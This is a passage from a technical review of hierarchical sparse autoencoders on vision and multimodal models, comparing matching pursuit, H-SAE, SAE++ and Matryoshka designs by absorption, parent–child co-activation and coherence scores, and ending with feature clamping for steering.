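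Half of the new animals were placed correctly for at least 99 per cent of their questions, and most of the errors came from a few others, including sparrows, owls, goldfish and ants. No slot at the lowest level was correct for a new animal, but the most strongly activated one usually belonged to a close relative. Pigs, for example, activated "cow", and newts activated "salamander". A similar test could be run on images by leaving some iNaturalist species out of an SAE's training set and checking whether its early features still respond to them as birds, insects or plants.

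## Other hierarchical designs tried on vision models

Besides nesting and hand-built taxonomies, researchers have tried three other ways to look for a hierarchy in vision models. The matching-pursuit SAE selects features one at a time, H-SAE attaches a small autoencoder to each general feature, and SAE++ trains a second autoencoder on the directions the first one learned.

### Matching pursuit

A standard SAE computes all its activations in one pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this with matching pursuit, a classical signal-processing algorithm that explains a vector piece by piece. Call the part that is still unexplained the remainder, $r$. At the start, $r = x - b_{\text{pre}}$. The encoder then repeats three operations:

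1. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every direction in the dictionary, each of length 1, and pick the feature $j$ with the largest.
2. Use this dot product, $d_j \cdot r$, as the feature's activation.
3. Subtract the activation times $d_j$ from $r$.

After $T$ rounds, at most $T$ features are active. The encoder uses the dictionary's directions instead of separate weights, and training adjusts those directions to make the final remainder small.

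Each round reduces the squared error by the square of the new activation, so extra rounds can't make the reconstruction worse. Users can therefore choose the number of active features after training, as with nested sparsity. On DINOv2, the error kept falling as Costa and colleagues added rounds, while the error of ReLU SAEs levelled off and that of TopK SAEs could rise beyond the $k$ they were trained for.

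The matching pursuit loop doesn't favour general features. In the earlier example of an image made of 3 animal + 4 dog + 1 grass, it would pick "dog" first, then "animal", then "grass", as nested sparsity does.

The case for a hierarchy rests instead on *conditional orthogonality*, an idea that Costa and colleagues adapted from work on language models. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$ in a hierarchy, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

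$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

Directions at the same level may overlap. For example, the direction for what distinguishes roosters would be perpendicular to the bird direction but could overlap heavily with the owl direction. A one-pass encoder handles this overlap poorly because a rooster would also activate "owl". Matching pursuit handles it better because, once it has subtracted "rooster", little is left to activate "owl".

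Costa and colleagues prove only that the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. The next feature chosen may still overlap with that one. Suppose the dictionary contains $b$ and $0.6b + 0.8r_o$, where $b$ stands for birds and $r_o$ for what sets roosters apart, and the embedding is $3b + r_o$. The loop picks $b$ first and leaves $r_o$. It then picks the other feature, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $b$, and the new remainder again has a bird component, now $-0.48$. Costa and colleagues report that in practice the remainder usually stays nearly perpendicular to all earlier choices.

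They first tested the design on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. The flat SAEs showed absorption. The nested dictionary avoided absorption in some runs, but gave sibling features negative components of one another, a side effect a commenter also found in Nabeshima's version. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered every direction exactly when siblings were unrelated or only slightly similar. At a sibling similarity of 0.9, it still separated the levels but activated only one child per parent.

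However, the other SAEs had to match the true average of 1.36 active features per input, while the matching-pursuit SAE could keep adding features until almost none of the input was left to reconstruct. This lack of sparsity pressure may explain part of its advantage.

### Better reconstruction, but perhaps more absorption

Matching pursuit's clearest benefit on real models is better reconstruction. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 25 on the final-layer vectors, including patch vectors, of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a plain vision transformer. Matching pursuit explained more variance at comparable sparsity on all four. Grandien and colleagues confirmed this with 64 active features. Matching pursuit had an FVU of 0.14 on DINOv2, versus 0.20 for TopK, and 0.15 versus 0.19 on patch vectors from the multimodal model Gemma-4. However, its encoder has to go through the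 dictionary 64 times instead of once.

The evidence for hierarchy is harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues measured overlap with the Babel score, which is the largest total overlap between any one direction and $m$ others. Dictionaries learned with matching pursuit had more overlap than those of standard SAEs, but the features activated together on a given input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues interpret this as conditional orthogonality.

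Absorption would produce the same pattern. If "rooster", "owl" and "gull" had each absorbed the bird direction, they would overlap strongly in the dictionary but rarely fire together. Matching pursuit could easily learn such features when the number of rounds is fixed. For a rooster embedding $b + r_o$, an absorbed "rooster" feature has a dot product of $\sqrt{2}$ and "bird" has one of 1. Matching pursuit picks "rooster", which leaves no residual for "bird", so the other rounds can be used for other concepts. The empty parent–child graph that Grandien and colleagues got on CLIP fits absorption better, since a conditionally orthogonal dictionary should activate "bird" and "rooster" together.

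### Features shared by images and text

Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on pooled image and caption embeddings from COCO, a data set with about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions. The models were CLIP, SigLIP, the newer SigLIP2 and AIMv2, another image–text model, and the SAEs used five active features per input. For each feature, the researchers compared its average activation on images with its average on text:

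$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_{\text{image}} + \bar{z}_{\text{text}}}$$

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0. In standard SAEs, most features scored near 0 or 1. Matching pursuit gave a much flatter distribution, with many features near the middle.

Their explanation is that the first rounds account for what distinguishes images from text, leaving a remainder that both share. If so, centring image and text embeddings separately before training, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, might achieve much of the same effect. Comparison with a flat SAE trained on embeddings centred this way would show how much matching pursuit adds.

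A middling score also doesn't prove that a feature means the same thing in both modalities, since a feature that fired on pictures of zebras and on captions about kitchens could score 0.5. A better test would use COCO's image-caption pairs to check whether an image and its own caption activate the same features more often than an image and a random caption do.

### A small autoencoder under each feature

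H-SAE, which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, has a top-level TopK SAE for general concepts and a small "expert" SAE under each top-level, or parent, feature. When a parent is active, its expert projects the input into a space of a few dimensions, picks one child feature and adds the child's direction to the reconstruction, so a corgi is represented as "dog" plus what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss includes a smaller term for reconstruction from the parents alone, to keep the parents meaningful. Since a child can fire only with its parent, the design rules out hard absorption between them. Muchane and colleagues tested H-SAE only on a language model, but Grandien and colleagues trained it on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 and concluded that its hierarchy "lacks semantic meaning". Their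 version was small, with 32 of 361 parents active at a time, so the average parent fired on about 9 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.2 per cent in the largest language-model version, which had about 16,000 parents. A larger top level might give more coherent parents on images too.

### SAE++: an autoencoder for directions

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second SAE on the feature directions learned by a first, which is possible because each direction is itself a vector in the embedding space. The lower SAE learns directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the model's vectors in the usual way. The upper SAE learns to reconstruct each $w_j$ from a few directions of its own. If the directions for "truck" and "jeep" share an upper feature, that feature may stand for vehicles.

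The two SAEs train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_1 S(z)\Big] + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big(\|w_j - \hat{w}_j\|^2 + \lambda_2 S(u_j)\Big)$$

where $\hat{w}_j$ is the upper SAE's reconstruction of $w_j$, $u_j$ is its list of activations for that direction, $S$ is a sparsity penalty and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the levels. The upper loss also changes the lower directions, pulling them towards positions that the upper SAE can easily reconstruct. In the main experiments, TopK rules allowed six lower features per input vector and two upper features per direction. Each lower feature's parent is the upper feature that its direction activates most.

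A more obvious design would train the upper SAE on the lower one's activations. Zhao and colleagues prove that two active upper features can't faithfully encode every combination of six lower ones once the dictionary is large enough, provided the decoder isn't too sensitive to small changes. SAE++ avoids this bottleneck because the reconstruction of $x$ never passes through the upper SAE. Its upper features therefore have no activations on images, so one can tell that "vehicle" is present only from its children.

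### Do early errors spread?

Zhao and colleagues also argue that nested dictionaries have a structural weakness, because an error in an early feature's direction carries over to every later prefix.

Their theorem makes this precise for a simplified model. It assumes that all directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that each prefix reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the space its directions span. For each prefix $t$, the theorem compares this space, $U_t$, with an ideal space of the same dimension, $M_t$, spanned by the concepts the prefix ought to contain. The mismatch is $\|P_{U_t} - P_{M_t}\|_F^2$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto a space and the norm adds up the squared entries. Suppose $q$ of the directions are perpendicular to every ideal space, and direction $i$ appears in $C_i$ prefixes. Each appearance wastes one dimension and adds at least 2 to the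 mismatch, so

$$\sum_t \|P_{U_t} - P_{M_t}\|_F^2 \;\geq\; 2 \sum_{i=1}^{q} C_i$$

With five prefixes, a bad direction costs at least 10 in the first group and at least 2 in the last.

The assumptions leave out much of what defines an SAE. These dictionaries have many more features than dimensions, so their features can't all be perpendicular. Projection also uses every direction on every input, while a faulty feature in a real SAE affects only the inputs it fires on.

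The comparison with SAE++ is weaker still. The theorem assumes that SAE++ assigns at most $q$ features to the wrong parent, each of which adds at most 2 to the error. For the nested dictionary, the mistakes are bad directions, and each adds exactly 2 after Zhao and colleagues divide the errors by the number of prefixes they appear in. SAE++ therefore does no worse if it makes no more mistakes than the nested dictionary. But a single bad upper feature could misplace hundreds of children at once. Zhao and colleagues write that the result is "not a universal claim" about how Matryoshka SAEs train.

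The underlying concern is still reasonable, given the tendency of early features to blend in common special cases.

### Coherence scores on multimodal models

Zhao and colleagues trained SAE++ and eight other SAEs on vectors from Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA. The vectors came from the vision encoder in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, but from a late layer of the language model in LLaVA. Each SAE had 20,000 lower and 10,000 upper features.

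Their score measures how similar a parent's children are. For each child, they average the embeddings that a separate vision model gives to all images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the child. A parent's score is the mean cosine similarity between its children's averages, and the overall score is the unweighted mean over all parents with at least two children. The table compares SAE++ with the Matryoshka SAE, first with the groups used in the main experiments and then with a shared clustering method.

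| Model and images | Matryoshka | SAE++ | Matryoshka, shared clustering | SAE++, shared clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.175 | 0.703 |
| Gemma-3, ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.722 |
| LLaVA, ImageNet | 0.747 | 0.896 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL, COCO | 0.461 | 0.980 | 0.706 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-3, COCO | 0.702 | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.852 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 0.811 | 0.941 | – | – |

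SAE++ also had the highest mean on iNaturalist and on a small data set of colours, so it led in all twelve combinations of model and data. In a separate test, steering whole SAE++ groups changed Qwen3-VL's captions more often than steering matched features from a nested dictionary.

The main comparison is problematic because a nested dictionary orders its features but doesn't assign them parents. According to one appendix, the Matryoshka SAE used its "native nested dictionary structure", but according to another, it "has no native cluster structure". Zhao and colleagues may have linked its features with the rule they used for flat SAEs, which assigns each child to the upper feature it fires with most often. This rule favours upper features that fire on almost everything, which may be why one flat SAE had a group of 7,774 children.

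The coherence test may even have reversed the parent and child levels. In the steering test, the nested dictionary had 20,000 features in its first group and 10,000 in its second. If the coherence test used the same layout, with 20,000 children and 10,000 parents, its children were the early, supposedly general features.

In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues stopped the upper loss from changing the lower directions, so the lower SAE was in effect an ordinary flat one and the upper SAE only grouped its features. The mean on Qwen3-VL and ImageNet was 0.633, higher than the Matryoshka SAE's 0.584. A flat TopK SAE grouped by co-activation scored 0.155, which shows how much the grouping method matters. Joint training raised the mean to 0.778.

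The shared clustering in the table's last two columns is a fairer comparison. It discards the original parents and groups each dictionary's directions by cosine similarity, with the same number of groups for every method. SAE++ still leads, by a wide margin on ImageNet and by 0.065 on COCO with Gemma-3. The other scores change a lot. The Matryoshka SAE scores lower on ImageNet and higher on COCO, and a flat SAE with a different activation rule, JumpReLU, goes from 0.076 to 0.572 on Qwen3-VL and ImageNet. The original ranking of the baselines therefore depended heavily on how their parents were assigned.

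### Groups of near-duplicates

The median scores are suspiciously high. For SAE++, the median is above 0.94 in eleven of the twelve combinations, and on Qwen3-VL with ImageNet it is 0.9999. A real family of concepts, such as "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle", should score clearly below 1 because the average images for its members should be similar but not identical. Two copies of "truck" would score almost exactly 1, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't penalise duplicates.

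The averages are harder to interpret because group sizes vary widely. On Qwen3-VL and ImageNet, SAE++ has 162 groups with at least two children, containing about 11,300 features in total. The median group has four children and the largest has 763. The smaller half of the groups holds at most 324 features, about 3 per cent of the total, but gets half the weight in the mean. Half of all groups score almost exactly 1 and the mean is 0.778, so the other half must average about 0.56.

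Small groups alone don't explain the high median. The Matryoshka SAE's median group has three children and the flat TopK SAE's has two, yet their median scores are 0.615 and 0.139. (The Matryoshka figures are themselves odd. Its 176 groups supposedly cover 62 per cent of 20,000 features, so the larger half would have to average about 140 children, although the largest group has only 148.)

Near-duplicates are a more likely explanation, and joint training can produce them. The upper SAE can reconstruct two directions more easily if they are almost the same, so its loss pulls similar directions together. The lower SAE has 20,000 features and only six are active at a time, so having some copies may do it little harm. When Zhao and colleagues blocked this influence, the median fell from 0.9999 to 0.701. They interpret the difference as better organisation of the concepts. This is also possible,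 and some of their examples, such as pinwheels and waterwheels under "rotating structures", are clearly not duplicates.

The shared clustering can't settle this, because a method that groups similar directions will also group duplicates. A direct test would be to merge all lower features with nearly identical directions and recompute the scores.

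## Do parent and child features activate together?

A photograph that activates a feature for roosters should also activate the feature for birds. Agreement with a taxonomy doesn't guarantee this, because an SAE could have sensible "bird" and "rooster" features that never fire on the same image. Grandien and colleagues tested whether parent and child features fire together in six kinds of SAE. Nested sparsity produced the most parent and child features that do, and the deepest hierarchies. However, about half of the features in its CLIP graph overlap so heavily with a sibling that they may be redundant. Soft absorption, in which a parent's activation weakens as its children's activations strengthen, was common whether or not the SAE was nested.

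### Drawing the graph

Of the six, only H-SAE has parent and child features built in. For the others, researchers have to work out after training which features belong together, usually from which ones activate together. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did this for text embeddings, sorting features into families with arrows from general features to specific ones.

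Grandien and colleagues used the later method of Wittenmayer and colleagues, which computes the share of a possible child's total activation that falls on inputs where the possible parent is also active. Suppose "tennis racket" fires on three photographs, with strengths of 5, 4 and 1, and "tennis" fires on only the first two. The share is 9/10. It is high even though "tennis" is inactive on a third of the photographs, because "tennis racket" fires only weakly on that one.

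Wittenmayer and colleagues supported the method with a user study. Five people rated each of 990 linked pairs from 1 to 5 for how closely the two features were related, after seeing the three images that activated each feature most. Another 110 pairs were random, and the researchers excluded everyone who rated one of these above 3. The high ratings suggest that features that fire together are usually related. However, participants saw only the top three images for each feature, so their ratings are weak evidence of how consistently a parent fires when its child does.

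Grandien and colleagues applied the method to the pooled embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2, and raised the threshold for an arrow from 0.75 to 0.9. Pooled embeddings represent the whole image, so they are more likely than patches to produce links such as the one between cows and fields. The higher threshold removes looser associations but keeps those where the background is nearly always present.

They used captioned web images from CC3M, with 500,000 for drawing the graph, another 500,000 for scoring it and the rest for training the SAEs. Drawing the graph took five steps:

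1. Drop features that fire on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, since shares computed from so few are unreliable.
2. Draw an arrow from parent to child wherever the share reaches 0.9.
3. Keep only top-level features with at least five descendants, along with those descendants.
4. Remove any feature whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary (about 307 features). Such features are often active on almost everything and mean nothing.
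5. Remove shortcuts. If arrows lead from birds to chickens and from chickens to roosters, a direct arrow from birds to roosters adds nothing.

The third step removes a lot of noise, but it also excludes small families. A valid "whale" feature with two children would not appear in the graph unless it had a parent of its own.

### Tennis and tennis rackets

Before comparing SAEs, Grandien and colleagues listed requirements for a good hierarchy, drawing on older research into taxonomies and semantic networks. They then turned each requirement into a score that needs no human labels. Their running example is a "tennis" feature with a child feature for tennis rackets. Their definition allows this because a child can be either a kind of its parent or a specific aspect of it.

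The most basic requirement is that a person can understand each feature. As a rough measure of this, they use the monosemanticity score, MS, with similarities taken from the encoder under study. They also use it to check that a child $c$ is more specific than its parent $p$. *Hierarchical abstractness* is 1 for a pair if

$$\text{MS}(p) < \text{MS}(c)$$

and 0 otherwise, so the average over all pairs is the share in which the child looks more specific. The score ignores the size of the difference, and it can't distinguish a general parent from an incoherent one. A parent that fires on unrelated images would pass easily as long as its children were coherent.

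The children of one parent should also resemble one another. For each child, the researchers average the embeddings of its 20 strongest images, weighted by activation, to get a vector $\bar{e}_c$. *Sibling similarity* is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of a parent's $n$ children:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\bar{e}_{c_i}, \bar{e}_{c_j})$$

The other four requirements concern activations on individual images. Let $a_p$ be the parent's activation and $a_c$ the child's. *Activation implication* is the probability that the parent is active when the child is:

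$$P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$$

Every image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis", and hard absorption lowers this score. The score resembles a measure in *From Atoms to Trees* (2026), which jointly trained several language-model SAEs and the links between their features. The graph contains only pairs that already passed a very similar test, so a high score is expected, and the number of pairs that passed is more informative.

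*Activation dominance* asks how often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active:

$$P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$$

Grandien and colleagues treat a feature's activation as the strength of evidence for a concept. Evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis, so the parent feature should usually activate at least as strongly as the child. They allow for exceptions, since one can be certain about a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash.

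*Refinement frequency* works in the other direction, from the parent to its children:

$$P(\text{at least one child active} \mid a_p > 0)$$

A photograph of tennis usually shows a racket, a court or a serve, so the "tennis" feature should often fire along with one of its children. The score needn't reach 1, because the dictionary may lack a feature for the relevant detail.

Finally, *conditional correlation* takes all the images on which at least one child is active and computes the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child:

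$$\rho\big(a_p,\ \max_c a_c\big)$$

A value of 1 means that the parent always rises with its strongest child, and a negative value means that it tends to fall.

### Soft absorption in numbers

The last score is meant to detect soft absorption, which happens when a child's direction contains part of its parent's. Suppose some photographs have embeddings of the form 3 tennis + $s$ racket, where tennis and racket are perpendicular unit vectors and $s$ is larger when the racket is more prominent. The tennis component is then the same in every photograph.

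If the SAE has learned the two directions separately, "tennis" has an activation of 3 on every photograph. Suppose instead that the "racket" feature has learned the direction 0.6 tennis + 0.8 racket. Each unit of its activation then also supplies 0.6 units of tennis, and the "tennis" feature supplies only the rest.

| $s$ | Clean: "tennis" | Clean: "racket" | Absorbing: "tennis" | Absorbing: "racket" |
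|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 0 | 5 |

Both versions reconstruct all four embeddings exactly. In the absorbing version, "tennis" fades as the racket becomes more prominent, and in the last row it disappears, which is hard absorption. The correlation between the two features is −1, but activation implication is still 0.75 and would be 1 without the last photograph. Training for sparsity favours the absorbing version because it uses one fewer feature in the last row and, if training uses an L1 penalty, has a lower penalty in every row.

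Even the clean version has a dominance of only 0.75, because "racket" is stronger than "tennis" in the last row, and its correlation is undefined because "tennis" never changes. An SAE's activations are the amounts of each feature needed to rebuild an embedding, not measures of how strong the evidence for a concept is. Low dominance or a correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of soft absorption.

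A negative correlation is better evidence, but it may have another cause. If preprocessing gives every embedding the same length, a larger racket component leaves less room for the others. At a length of 5, one photograph might be 4 tennis + 3 racket and another 3 tennis + 4 racket, so one activation would fall as the other rose even if the features were clean. Checking whether the child's direction overlaps with the parent's would distinguish the two explanations. The overlap is 0.6 in the absorbing version of the example and 0 in the clean one.

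### Six SAEs compared

Each SAE had 6,144 features (6,137 for H-SAE), and the researchers trained three of each kind with different random seeds. Besides CLIP and DINOv2, they used Gemma-4 E2B, a small multimodal model from Google. The table shows how many features were in the graph and how many of these were at the third level or deeper.

| SAE | In graph: CLIP | In graph: DINOv2 | In graph: Gemma-4 | Level 3+: CLIP | Level 3+: DINOv2 | Level 3+: Gemma-4 |
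|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 | 80 | 102 | 28 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 465 | 1,096 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Nested dictionary | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 | 1,147 | 315 | 588 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EWG-SAE, a design from language-model research, divides the dictionary into separate groups and penalises activity least in the smallest group, which should encourage general features there. It was no better than the flat TopK SAE and often slightly worse. The sixth kind, matching pursuit, is missing from the table because its graph on CLIP was empty.

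About a third of the flat TopK SAE's features could be placed in the CLIP graph, even though that SAE has no nesting. These features scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so the links mostly make sense. Their activations followed the hierarchy much less closely, with low scores for dominance, refinement frequency and conditional correlation.

Low refinement frequency doesn't necessarily mean that the hierarchy is wrong. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when it is cheaper to represent several related concepts by their shared parent alone. In their model, each of $k$ active children consists of the parent's direction plus a detail of size $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Using all the children costs $k\lambda$ and leaves no error, while using only the parent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is therefore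 at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three children and $\alpha = 1$, this happens at a cost of 1.5 per feature. With only one child, it never does. If the parent is active anyway, as it should be in a nested dictionary, adding a child pays only if $\alpha^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the threshold on artificial data and tested its consequences on a language model, not on images. But the same trade-off could explain why "tennis" often fires without "racket", since a feature for something else in the picture might reduce the error more. (They also call this absorption, although here the parent replaces the children. In the sense that Chanin and colleagues gave the word, the child replaces the parent.)

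Both kinds of Matryoshka SAE had better activation scores than the flat one overall, and nested sparsity generally did better than nested dictionaries. The second result is surprising because only the nested-dictionary loss encourages general features to stay on. On CLIP, however, the nested-dictionary SAE had fewer than half as many linked features as the flat SAE, and the nested-sparsity SAE had the most.

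The next table gives three more results on CLIP. The first is the average monosemanticity score, on which a feature that fired equally on all images would get about 0.4. The second is the correlation between the similarity of two features at the bottom of the graph and the depth of their closest shared ancestor. The third is the average overlap between siblings, meaning the number of images that activate both divided by the number that activate either.

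| SAE | Monosemanticity | Similarity and shared ancestry | Sibling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 0.616 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.530 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Nested dictionary | 0.455 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Nested sparsity | 0.598 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| H-SAE | near chance | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Grandien and colleagues conclude that the nested dictionary learns mostly abstract features, with children hardly more specific than their parents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* seems to contradict this, since its nested dictionaries scored slightly above flat SAEs, but the two papers measured different things. That paper averaged over the whole dictionary, with about 20 active features per image and a different encoder to measure similarity. Grandien and colleagues averaged only over features in the graph, with 64 active per image. Late features in a nested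 dictionary may also be hard to score, because they only need to add what the earlier ones leave out. For example, a feature for what sets roosters apart from other birds could fire on red combs in unrelated pictures.

The low score could also mean that the features are incoherent rather than abstract. The second column is weak evidence against this, since similar features share a parent slightly more consistently in the nested dictionary than in the flat SAE. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to both, because Grandien and colleagues trained them without the extra loss term that revives dead features.

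### An imposed tree and an empty one

H-SAE has high refinement frequency by design, because each active parent activates one of its children. However, the children don't always have a recognizable meaning related to the parent. One parent responds to environmental scenes and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms, but their children have no clear connection to these themes, and the top images of some children have nothing visible in common. Hierarchical abstractness is close to zero, so the parent is nearly always more specific than the child.

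The sibling-similarity baseline points to the same problem. For two randomly chosen H-SAE features, the average embeddings of their top images have a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.61 for the flat TopK SAE. Unrelated images can produce such high values, because an average over many of them comes close to the average of the whole collection. If each feature's top 20 images were random, with equal weights and a typical similarity of 0.4 between images, the expected value would be about

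$$\frac{0.4}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.4} \approx 0.93$$

H-SAE's features are closer to this than to the flat SAE's features. A high sibling similarity therefore means little unless it clearly exceeds the SAE's own baseline.

Grandien and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work, with a fixed structure for the upper levels and freely discovered features below. Based on H-SAE's results, the fixed part would probably need a way to keep child features coherent.

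Matching pursuit has the opposite problem, because its features are rarely active together. On Gemma-4, the graph method found one parent with its children in two of the three runs. To check whether the method caused the empty graph on CLIP, the researchers replaced it with masked cosine similarity, which produced a graph of 504 features. In that graph, the parent was active in only 12 per cent of the cases where the child was, and the child was more specific in only 3 per cent of pairs.

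For the other SAEs, this second measure changed the graphs but preserved the main trends. Grandien and colleagues still list their reliance on one method of drawing graphs, which selects pairs by only one of the requirements, as a limitation. A different method might suit some SAEs better.

### Does a denser code explain the deeper graph?

Nested sparsity could have scored higher simply because it activates more features. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a nested-sparsity SAE with the same dictionary size and weighting, and without TopK it had about 1,050 active features per image. With that many active, parent and child features would often activate together by chance.

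Grandien and colleagues ruled this out by keeping only each SAE's 64 strongest activations per image, both for drawing the graph and for scoring it. All six SAEs therefore have the same number of active features on each image, except in rare cases where fewer than 64 are positive. With 64 of 6,144 features active, a typical feature fires on about 1 per cent of images, so a parent that fires on 90 per cent of the images where its child fires is far above chance.

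Redundancy is a more serious concern. The average overlap between siblings is 0.32 for nested sparsity and at most 0.02 for the others. On CLIP, about 1,700 of the 3,341 nested sparsity features in the graph, or half, have an overlap of more than 0.5 with their closest sibling. On DINOv2, about 700 of 1,976 do.

Features that overlap this much can also create extra levels. Suppose feature A fires on 100 images, B on 85 of these and C on 72 of B's, all with equal strength. A is always active when B is, but B is active on only 85 per cent of A's images, so the method draws an arrow from A to B but not from B to A. It draws an arrow from B to C for the same reason. The graph then has three levels, even if all three features stand for the same thing.

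The scores at different depths fit this explanation. In the nested-sparsity graph on CLIP, second-level features are clearly more specific than first-level ones, but deeper levels hardly differ from the second. Refinement frequency rises with depth, from top-level features that seldom fire with any of their children to deeper ones that often do. Grandien and colleagues describe the deeper levels as similar features that frequently occur together, with "increasingly subtle hierarchical relations".

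The overlapping features are probably not exact copies, though. With 64 active features, nested sparsity has an FVU of 0.112, almost the same as the flat SAE's 0.110. If many of those 64 were copies, the error should be noticeably higher. Two features can fire on the same images and still have different directions, each representing a different aspect of those images. Merging siblings with very high overlap and redrawing the graph would show how many of the 1,147 deep features remain.

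Grandien and colleagues argue that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure, but because of the limit of 64, they also did not test this. The nested-sparsity SAE without the limit would be an obvious one to test, though its graph might contain many more chance links.

### What the encoder changes

The DINOv2 graphs are about 40 to 60 per cent of the size of the CLIP graphs, except for H-SAE, whose graph size is fixed. Grandien and colleagues attribute this partly to DINOv2's embeddings being less similar to each other. Two random images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 in CLIP and 0.01 in DINOv2, so fewer pairs of DINOv2 features are frequently active together.

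They found the same trends in the scores on both encoders and concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from how SAEs are trained. The ranking by graph size mostly supports this conclusion. Among the SAEs without a built-in tree, nested sparsity has the largest graph on all three models. Its advantage in depth depends more on the encoder. On CLIP, 34 per cent of the features in its graph are at the third level or deeper, compared with 4 per cent for the flat TopK SAE. On DINOv2, the shares are 16 and 12 per cent.

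The flat SAE's graph has 225 parents with an average of 13 children each on CLIP, but only 25 parents with an average of 58 children each on Gemma-4. The larger groups on Gemma-4 may come from features that are active on a large share of inputs rather than from broad concepts.

Graph size varies little between random seeds. For the flat TopK SAE on CLIP, the standard deviation is 42 features out of 2,120. But Choi and colleagues' results on retrained dictionaries suggest that many of the concepts and links don't return each time.

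### Birds, pools and a feature called "asheville"

A nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP produced a hierarchy that runs from birds to chickens and then to hens, roosters and eggs. It also includes angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. The grouping doesn't follow biology, but it is reasonable for a model that works with pictures and captions.

Another top-level feature stands for "pool". Its children respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards feature splits into two further groups. Swimming pools and billiard tables look nothing alike, but English captions use "pool" for both, and CLIP was trained on captions. The scores can't easily detect this mistake because they measure similarity with CLIP's own embeddings. If CLIP places the two kinds of pool close together, their features will score well as siblings. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was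 trained without captions, would be a stricter test.

Some groups have no such explanation. One parent responds mainly to birds in flight against an open sky, and its children include features for the moon and for plants. This looks like the problem with fields and cows, where things that share a background end up in the same family. The automatic naming method labeled this parent "asheville", the name of a city in North Carolina. Most children of another parent, labeled "moroccan", are noisy, and some respond to placeholder graphics rather than photographs. Removing features with low interpretability scores before drawing the graph could have prevented the second failure but not the first.

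Grandien and colleagues write that most of the nested-sparsity hierarchies make sense to people, but they give no count and didn't ask outside raters to judge the hierarchies. They describe their scores as a complement to human inspection, since a score based on image embeddings can't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people.

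## Editing features to steer search, steer multimodal models and test for bias

Researchers also use SAE features to change what a model does. They strengthen, weaken or switch off a feature and see how a search engine, a multimodal chatbot or a classifier responds. These edits can be useful, and they are also another way to test a feature's name. Strengthening a "pencil" feature, for example, should make a chatbot mention pencils if its name is accurate. In the published experiments, the edits usually move the output towards the named concept. It is much less clear that hierarchical training helps, because none of the experiments compares a nested SAE with an ordinary flat one.

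### Encode, edit, decode

All of the steering experiments use the same basic operation. An SAE encodes a vector $x$ as a list of activations, and the researcher replaces the activation $a_k$ of one feature with a chosen value $c$, which researchers call clamping. The decoder then turns the edited list into a new vector $x'$, which takes the place of $x$ in the rest of the system. Since the decoder only adds up weighted directions, the new vector differs from the original by

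$$x' - x = (\hat{x} - x) + (c - a_k)\, d_k$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the unedited reconstruction and $d_k$ is the feature's direction. The second term is the intended edit. The first is the reconstruction error, which changes the vector even if $c = a_k$ and the researcher has edited nothing.

This error is small in a nested-sparsity SAE that uses all its positive activations. It is much larger in a nested dictionary with 20 active features, which leaves between a fifth and a third of the variance of CLIP's pooled embedding unexplained, depending on its size. Adding $x - \hat{x}$ back after decoding removes the error. The edit then amounts to adding $(c - a_k)\, d_k$ to the original vector, so the SAE supplies only a direction and the feature's current activation.

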